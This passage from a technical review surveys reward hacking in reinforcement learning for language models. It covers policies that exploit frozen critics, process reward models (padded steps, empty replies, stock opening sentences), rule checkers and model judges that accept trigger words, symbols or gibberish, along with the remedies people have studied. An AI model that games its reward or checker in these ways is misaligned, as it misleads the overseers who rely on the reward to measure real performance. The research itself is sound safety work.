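Other common warning signs also showed no problem. The average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate, and the policy's choices were about as varied as before. Accuracy on the training problems even rose, from 43% at the start to 50% at step 250. Across saved versions of the policy, the number of restatements correlated at −0.87 with validation accuracy, compared with −0.51 for length. Restatement might therefore be a good signal for when to stop this kind of run, although Li and colleagues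 found it only by looking back at a run that had already failed.

### Replacing the score with a pass or a fail

The version that Li and colleagues recommend keeps a length correction and turns the result into a binary reward:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's final score, $b(\ell)$ is the correction for a response of length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. They chose $\tau = 0.5215$ so that, in a sample of 512 responses, the rule passed as many as the verifier accepted. The rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of that sample.

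Suppose two correct responses have corrected scores of 0.95 and 0.80, and the difference is due only to length. A continuous reward gives the first response 0.15 more, which encourages the policy to copy its length. The binary reward gives both 1, because a higher score doesn't increase the reward once a response has passed the threshold. Length can still matter near the threshold, since a wrong answer at 0.51 needs only a small increase to pass.

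Three runs with this reward lasted between 310 and 378 steps, and response length stayed within 13% of its starting value in all of them. The reward used a length correction of 91%, even stronger than in the four continuous runs. Judging by the trend in those runs, this should have made responses even longer, so the threshold probably kept length steady. The threshold doesn't work alone, however, because with a simple cut-off at 0.6 and no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

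The number of gradient steps per batch also mattered. All of these runs took one step on each batch of 1,024 responses. Of 29 earlier runs that took several steps per batch, 23 became unstable, including some that used the real verifier.

After 300 steps, one of the runs without the verifier averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the verifier. Li and colleagues describe this as matching supervised PPO. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so PPO gained only 1.8 points. A test with so little room for improvement can't show much difference between rewards. The three runs also had the same recorded seed settings, and every experiment trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The result is better evidence that a frozen critic can keep a policy stable for 300 steps than that it can improve a policy as much as a verifier can.

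### Why the ranking held while the threshold drifted

Even the stable runs exploited the critic a little. The share of responses that passed exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300. Over the same period, the true success rate on the training problems rose from about 52% to 53–54%, so most of the increase in measured reward came from wrong answers that passed.

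Li and colleagues found no sign of this in the critic's ranking. When they applied the frozen critic to responses from different stages of training in two of the three runs, its AUC did not change significantly.

The two results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the reward depends on where they fall relative to a fixed threshold. For example, if two correct responses score 0.80 and 0.70 and two incorrect ones score 0.50 and 0.40, the AUC is 1 and the threshold of 0.5215 separates the correct responses from the incorrect ones. If training raises all four scores by 0.05, the AUC is still 1, but the incorrect response now at 0.55 passes. Training tends to cause this kind of shift because it makes the policy more likely to write whatever the critic scores highly, whether or not the answer is correct. The best threshold for each set of responses ranged from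 0.33 to 0.64 in the runs that stayed healthy.

A stable AUC is therefore weak evidence that a critic is still safe to use as a reward. In the continuous run that ended with 68 restatements per response, the AUC fell only from 0.968 to 0.932. Comparing the pass rate with a small sample of verified answers would show the drift more directly.

The critic can do much worse on responses unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues tried a limit of 1,024 tokens, which let fewer than 1% of responses finish. Only 21% of the responses the critic scored above the threshold were correct, compared with about 90% at the usual limit of 5,120. When they trained a policy on the raw score under the shorter limit, the share of training problems it solved rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its validation accuracy at full length fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. A limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off about half of the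 responses, did not cause these problems after they recalculated the length correction and the threshold.

Using the real verifier for some responses also reduced the drift. In one run, the verifier scored a random half of the responses and the critic scored the rest. By the end, the measured reward exceeded the true success rate by 1.3 points overall, and by 2.6 points on the half that the critic scored. The 2.6-point gap is about half the gap in the runs without a verifier, so training on the verified responses seems to have reduced how much the policy exploited the critic on the others.

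## How do policies exploit process reward models?

A policy can exploit a process reward model (PRM) by writing too many steps or too few. When training adds up the step scores, each extra step raises the reward, so the policy pads its solutions. When training uses the lowest step score, an extra step can only lower the reward, and the policy may learn to write one harmless sentence and stop. Better ways of combining the scores delay these exploits, but they can't correct a PRM that gives high scores to empty or wrong steps. The more successful methods also check the final answer and limit how much the PRM can add to the reward.

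In all the experiments below, the PRM's output is the reward or part of it.

### What each way of combining scores rewards

Suppose a solution has three steps and the PRM scores each one 0.6, for a total of 1.8. If the policy adds a fourth step that only repeats the third and also scores 0.6, the total rises to 2.4, although the solution is no better.

Now suppose the reward for each step is instead the change in score since the previous step, starting from zero. The first step gets 0.6 and the others get 0, so the redundant step adds nothing to the total. These rewards always add up to the last score because the scores in between cancel. The redundant step also leaves the minimum score unchanged.

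| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Sum of differences | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Redundant step added | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Easy closing remark added | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Difficult step added | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Safe opening sentence only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

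The last row shows the opposite problem, where a single safe sentence scores higher than the full solution under every rule except the sum. The sum favours long responses when scores are positive, while the minimum favours short ones because each extra step is another chance of a low score.

### When differences leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers ran into the padding problem long before language models, in reward shaping that adds a bonus for progress when the main reward is rare. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A forward move therefore nets 2 and a backward move nets −1, so the bicycle can ride back and forth indefinitely and gain 1 per round trip. This happened in a 1998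 experiment, where an agent that earned a bonus for driving towards the goal rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the bonus is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For a response of $T$ steps, let $s_0$ be the prompt and $s_t$ the text after step $t$. The discounted bonuses add up to

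$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every finished response has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on the prompt alone, so all responses to the prompt lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The best policy therefore doesn't change, however inaccurate the potential is. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can change the best policy in some task.

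According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the value of each state under the best policy, which makes a PRM trained on success rates a natural candidate. With no discounting, the reward still to come after step $t$ is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, the final reward minus a baseline. A PRM used this way does the same job as PPO's critic at lambda = 1, where errors add noise but don't change the average update. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn value estimates, the bonus leads to the same updates as starting from different initial estimates, so it acts as a first guess that later experience can correct.

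The guarantee no longer holds if training keeps the PRM's score for the last step. The total reward becomes $R + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the policy can gain by raising that score, as the easy closing remark does in the table. If there is also no verifier, the last score is the whole objective. Setting it to zero would then give every response the same total, and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

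Discounting causes a subtler problem. If training uses plain differences, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, but discounts later rewards, the scores no longer cancel completely. What remains is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t),$$

which rewards the policy for spending many steps at high scores. Counting only increases in the score also breaks the guarantee. A policy could then make a mistake, correct it and earn the same increase again, much like the bicycle.

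### Adding up the scores

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), an early study of PRMs in training, shows what happens without such protection. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO on mathematics problems. (They are a different group from the one that measured reward model overoptimisation.) The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus the PRM's score for each step. The PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd's "hard" labels, with eight completions per step.

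The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one response to a question about a number sequence, the first steps only stated a plan, such as to understand the pattern, and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total came to 146. Even at 0.13 per step, 39 useless steps add up to more reward than a correct answer.

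Most of the problem comes from summing the PRM's scores. The PRM gave the emoji a low score, but any positive score adds to the total. Even the high scores for empty announcements may have been reasonable, because this PRM estimates whether a solution can still succeed, and announcing a plan doesn't prevent success. But summing the scores rewards the same estimate again at every step.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, called clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $p_k$ and caps the result at zero:

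$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.4 gets −0.3. Extra steps therefore can't raise the total reward, and those that score below 0.7 lower it.

The second remedy, delta, gives each step its score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. Starting from any step before the last, the PRM rewards add up to that step's score, so adding more steps after it doesn't increase the total.

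Delta resembles potential-based shaping but isn't a form of it, because it subtracts in the opposite direction and its total over a whole response is the score of the first step, which the policy can influence. Delta limits the damage from a misleading score, but each step still gets credit for its own score, so an empty step that scores 0.98 gets more credit from the PRM than a useful one that scores 0.7.

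The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the policy always picks its most likely token. Except where noted, training lasted five passes through the data.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| Correct answers and summed PRM scores, after one pass | 11.2 |
| Correct answers and normalised PRM scores, after two passes | 29.7 |
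| Correct answers and normalised PRM scores | 12.4 |
| Correct answers and clip | 30.3 |
| Correct answers and delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answers, clip and delta | 31.4 |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but the PRM then contributed little. Across six models, adding the PRM with both remedies changed this accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

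Simpler corrections for length did not solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by repeating its last sentence, the padded version could still score higher than the original, whether they divided the scores by the number of steps or subtracted a fixed penalty per step.

### Using the lowest score instead

Problems like these put some developers off PRMs. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt, as *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out. DeepSeek gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still considered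 PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, and in its earlier *DeepSeekMath* experiments, step scores had improved training.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the main cause of the hacking is the sum. People who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions usually judge each solution by its lowest step score, so they made training do the same. In their method, PURE, if step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

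$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores,

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i,$$

and then add up the results as usual. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. They used $\tau = 0.1$.

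In one training example, a response had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The PRM correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores, but summing the scores produced misleading credits. The planning steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit, including some that had scored well, because bad steps came after them. Training on these credits teaches the policy to plan and never solve. With PURE, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step's credit was the lowest, at −0.32.

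Training on the summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum score instead raised the average to 49.3% without a verifier, compared with 48.3% for a verifier alone, and took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. When Cheng and colleagues added verified rewards on a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3%.

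Nearly all of that last gain comes from a single benchmark with 40 problems, where the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three rewards average between 45.3% and 46.0%. On the two other models, the combined reward leads by 2.5 to 3.5 points even without the small benchmark. All of these scores come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't reflect any later decline.

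When Cheng and colleagues trained a policy with the PRM as the only reward, it began to exploit the PRM at step 270. The PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every run without a verifier. The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's design. It scores each step using only the text so far, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows. Scoring a reply by its lowest-scoring step adds to the problem, because a reply with no real steps has no bad step to lower its reward.

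In another case, the policy put its whole response into one very long step. The cause was the baseline in an early version of the method, not the step scores or their sum. This baseline subtracted the group's average step score once for every step, so responses with more steps lost more. It also broke the rule that a baseline must not depend on what the policy writes later, because it depended on the number of steps remaining.

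Mixing in verified rewards kept training stable in the main runs, but another 7-billion-parameter model, trained with twice the weight on the PRM, collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the verifier had begun marking long, highly repetitive responses as correct.

Averaging is another way to stop the reward from growing with length. *rePIRL* (2026) uses an average for this reason, though in training the PRM itself. But an average lets good steps make up for bad ones. If a solution has only a single step, scored 0.2, adding nine easy steps scored 1.0 raises its mean to 0.92 but leaves its minimum at 0.2. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the mean and the minimum on medical exam questions with everything else equal. With the mean, the PRM reward approached 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the minimum, accuracy improved and stayed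 above the untrained model's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in checklist-based rewards, where easy items can make up for a missed critical one.

### When the scores themselves are at fault

Replacing the sum of step scores with another rule does not fully solve the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two open PRMs without summing their step scores. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The Qwen PRM identifies the first error, so they used its lowest step score. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using each PRM as the only reward.

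The paper summarises the result as PRM scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. Its two runs failed differently. With the Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty mathematics, and the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never passed 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the policy came to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero.

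To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training, the policy had scored 0.246, so style accounts for

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57% survived the rewording, but it is hardly evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. Much of it probably reflects mathematical content that the PRM overrates.

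The Skywork result is a failure of the scores, because the last step scored high even though the answer was wrong. The Qwen case is less clear. An opening sentence contains no error, so a PRM that detects errors should score it highly. But a response without errors isn't necessarily a solution, and taking the minimum step score doesn't reward finishing one.

The PRMs also had little chance to help in this experiment, because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size; 3–4% of the 30 problems is only about one. With so few correct solutions to reinforce, the policy could increase its reward mainly by raising the scores of wrong ones. The result shows how quickly a policy can exploit these PRMs, but it doesn't rule out real gains on easier problems.

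Tests without any training, using the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork PRM, point to the same weakness in the scores. Rewording a solution or changing its length barely affected either PRM's scores. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork. Removing the question lowered it by just 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork, so both PRMs rate a solution highly even when the input omits the problem.

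Tiwari and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for short text strings that raise the scores of faulty solutions. The strings worked very well against the small Skywork model, including on new problems, but hardly at all against the larger one. They did not raise the Qwen model's scores, yet the policy exploited that model faster and more completely. Resistance to this kind of attack is therefore a poor predictor of how well a PRM will resist exploitation when used as a reward.

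### How the labels shape the exploit

The type of exploit also depends on the labels the PRM was trained on. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without human labels or answer checks. They used a 14-billion-parameter language model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, judging several solutions together, and used reinforcement learning to train the PRM to find the most plausible position of the first error. For comparison, they trained a second PRM from the same model on the same solutions, but with human labels from PRM800K.

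The unsupervised and supervised PRMs were equally good at judging finished solutions, with average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0% when each chose the best of eight answers. They behaved very differently as rewards, even though both used PURE's minimum. The supervised PRM led to reward hacking in every model tested, and training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the unsupervised PRM, both mathematics models completed all 532 iterations without any sign of hacking, and the smaller one finished about 4 points more accurate than when trained with a verifier. Cheng and colleagues had called hacking inevitable when a PRM is the only reward, but these runs suggest that whether it occurs depends on the PRM and on how long training lasts.

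A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model exploited both PRMs. With the supervised PRM, around iteration 30, it began to produce empty or almost empty replies, which scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, around iteration 100, it began to write one sensible opening step and then stop. For example, when asked to solve $|2n-7| = 3$, it explained only that there were two cases and scored 0.99.

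The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate the effects of these differences, Gadetsky and colleagues used the unsupervised PRM to label the solutions, then trained a third PRM on those labels with the ordinary supervised method.

| Source of the labels | Training method for the PRM | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Supervised | Empty or nearly empty replies |
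| Language model | Reinforcement learning | One sensible opening step |
| Language model's PRM | Supervised | The whole solution as one long step |

The third PRM used the same training method as the first, but the empty replies disappeared. The labels therefore seem to determine whether empty replies earn a high reward. The test covers only one policy model, and it doesn't show which feature of the human labels made empty replies score well.

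The three exploits are not equally harmful. When an empty reply earns 0.65, the score is wrong. A correct opening step should get a high score, but the rule should not give full reward to an unfinished solution. A policy that writes the whole solution as one step defeats the purpose of scoring each step, but it still solves the problem.

These experiments also weaken the case that adding a small share of verified rewards is a general remedy for hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues added verified rewards on 10% of the data, as PURE does, but this didn't reliably delay hacking. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the supervised PRM, hacking began earlier. They suggest that a larger share or a different weighting might work better.

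### Training that benefits from process rewards

Later work has used step scores successfully by giving them a smaller role, for example by using them only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that edits videos with software tools while a judge model scores each of its turns. With a constant weight on those scores, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished result fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero over updates 20 to 30 prevented most of the damage. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 when only the finished result counted. The gain is small, and the schedule relies on knowing when the exploit begins, which was learned by watching an earlier run fail.

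Another approach keeps the PRM throughout but ties it to a verifier. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a PRM partly on its own predictions for later steps, much as a bootstrapping critic learns, which makes its scores change more smoothly from step to step. The policy's reward is a weighted average,

$$r = a\, r_{\text{PRM}} + (1-a)\, r_{\text{verifier}}.$$

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $a$ is below 0.5, a wrong answer cannot earn more than a correct one, whatever the PRM's output. Zhang and colleagues report gains in eight models and say they matched other methods' results with 2,500 training examples instead of 50,100.

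The strictest arrangement gives the process reward only to correct answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train judge models to critique two responses and then pick the better one. A wrong choice earns 0, and a right choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human's. In two models, this consistently beat rewarding the choice alone. Because human critiques are scarce, the researchers also train a network to predict the reward and keep updating it as the judge changes, which addresses one weakness of a frozen PRM.

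*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does not use a learned PRM. Its models start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many passes. The process reward is the success rate of completions from a partly filled text minus the success rate of completions from scratch, and only responses that do better than their group's average receive it. This estimate is noisy because it uses a single extra completion, but there is no scoring network to exploit. The method gave the best results on most of the benchmarks tested.

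## How do policies exploit answer checkers and model judges?

A policy exploits a verifier by learning to write responses that the verifier accepts whether or not the answer is right. How often the verifier errs therefore matters less than whether the policy can cause the error at will. Rule-based checkers of mathematics rarely allow this, because they usually err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Model judges reject fewer of those answers, but many judges accept responses that contain no answer, and policies have learned to exploit this during training.

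The experiments below use the verifier's verdict or the reward model's score as the reward. Most of the training runs used GRPO or a closely related algorithm, so they had no critic.

### False rejections and false acceptances

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, on solutions to problems from four mathematical training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of the correct answers. For example, a checker may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The checkers rejected correct answers more often when a stronger model had written the solutions. On general science questions, the checker Huang and colleagues used for training recognised only 47% of the correct answers.

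Small differences in a checker's configuration can also change how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit it cites, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the stored ones.

Other rule-based verifiers make the opposite error, such as test suites, which tend to accept incorrect programs because they cover only the cases someone thought of. Another audit in the survey searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

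Model judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some models instead reject too many correct answers, such as a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

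### Random errors and errors the policy can cause

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses to a problem and 40 are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct responses and 20% of the wrong ones, at random.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong | 12 | 48 |

The average reward is 0.48. Subtracting it gives correct responses an average advantage of $0.9 - 0.48 = 0.42$ and wrong ones $0.2 - 0.48 = -0.28$. With a perfect verifier the advantages would be 0.6 and −0.4, so the noise has shrunk both to 70% of their proper size. The factor is

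$$J = \text{share of correct responses accepted} - \text{share of wrong responses accepted} = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7.$$

The policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal.

The same table, with the same initial error rates, could also describe a verifier that accepts any response containing a certain phrase. In that case, the 12 wrong responses that passed are the only wrong ones that contain it. A response with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, so its advantage is 0.52, which is higher than the average for correct responses. Training therefore makes the phrase more likely. Once every response contains it, the verifier accepts all 100, every advantage is zero, and the policy can learn nothing more from the problem.

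### How much noise training can survive

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO over a whole training run. If $p$ is the probability that the policy writes a wrong solution, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which GRPO divides by. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is above zero, wrong solutions die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong solutions take over. Noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The policy must sometimes find a correct solution, however, because at $p = 1$ nothing changes.

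Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and randomly flipped some of its rewards. As predicted, learning reversed at $J = 0$. Because training runs end long before the theory's limit, noise still lowers accuracy. The model scored 20.8 without noise. At $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

Some models tolerate far more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for a fixed share of the questions. With 40% flipped ($J$ = 0.2), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4. A KL penalty can also stop the policy from recovering fully, because noise weakens the reward signal but not the pull towards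 the starting policy.

One result seems to contradict the theory. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer benchmark. Researchers still disagree about whether clipping strengthened a useful behavior the model already had or the benchmark's problems were in its earlier training data. Either way, a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a noisy verifier works.

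### Which errors a policy learns to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a perfect checker for long decimal sums, so they could always compare the measured reward with the true one. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

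| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false rejections or acceptances | Slower learning, usually with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
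| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

Policies learned to avoid the false rejections. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated words that caused errors in the language detector.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned the style of writing that goes with each word. "Certainly" came at the start of an otherwise normal solution. "python" came with a program and invented output, and the answers were wrong. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$,

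$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the pattern and $A^*$ is the advantage under the perfect checker. A common pattern with a negative $C(t)$ leads to collapse, because rewarding it teaches the policy a bad method. If $C(t)$ is positive, accuracy levels off instead. Rare patterns with a negative $C(t)$ tend to die out before the policy can exploit them.

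A checker with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate policy. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policy ended up less accurate, apparently because the errors pushed its answers in one direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) similarly reports that two verifier patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

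Errors that nobody planted may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. False acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy seems to have found no general way to cause them.

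*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training gives developers no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Detecting them requires an outside check on correctness, and the paper proposes auditing a sample of responses and using the resulting labels to correct the updates. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some of the updates. When accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, using it for one update in ten prevented most of the damage, but preventing collapse required it for every second update. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

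### Judges that accept empty answers

To reduce false rejections, Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this combined checker averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also finds that a strong model verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

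A hybrid of rules and a model judge accepts a response if either part accepts it, so the rules can't block the judge's false acceptances. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to be more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct ones it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 policy updates, the training reward jumped while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. Its best average score was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone.

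Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges on 13 types of empty or misleading answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted meaningless symbols 29.5% of the time. The original judge accepted them 23.6% of the time, yet no policy had exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger policy may exploit a judge that a weaker one did not.

Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning did much better. One with 3 billion parameters accepted at most 1.1% of misleading answers of the main types. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that misleading text can steer a judge's written reasoning and has less to influence when the judge gives only a verdict.

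Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same kind of exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted them even though it had the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such phrases and symbols on several judges and five datasets.

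| Judge | Average share accepted (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with added examples of empty answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

All of these judges are now old, so newer ones may do better. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their standard, and its results suggest that they may have underestimated how much their policy was hacking.

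The two general-purpose Qwen models show that a larger judge was not necessarily safer. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller model's to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's input worked better in mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where the judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

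The last two rows of the table show the effect of retraining. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing training examples for judges. The new judge agreed with humans about as well as before. Most of the improvement came from the existing examples, and the added ones mainly reduced the worst cases. Both versions were trained to give direct verdicts, which fits what Huang and colleagues found.

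Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the new judge. Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against their own judge before and after retraining it, as Gupta and Joshi describe. With the original judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. After they retrained the judge on exploits found by a search, the average number of false acceptances in a run fell from 655 to 42, and no run on either of their two datasets collapsed this way. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

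### Policies that rewrite the tests

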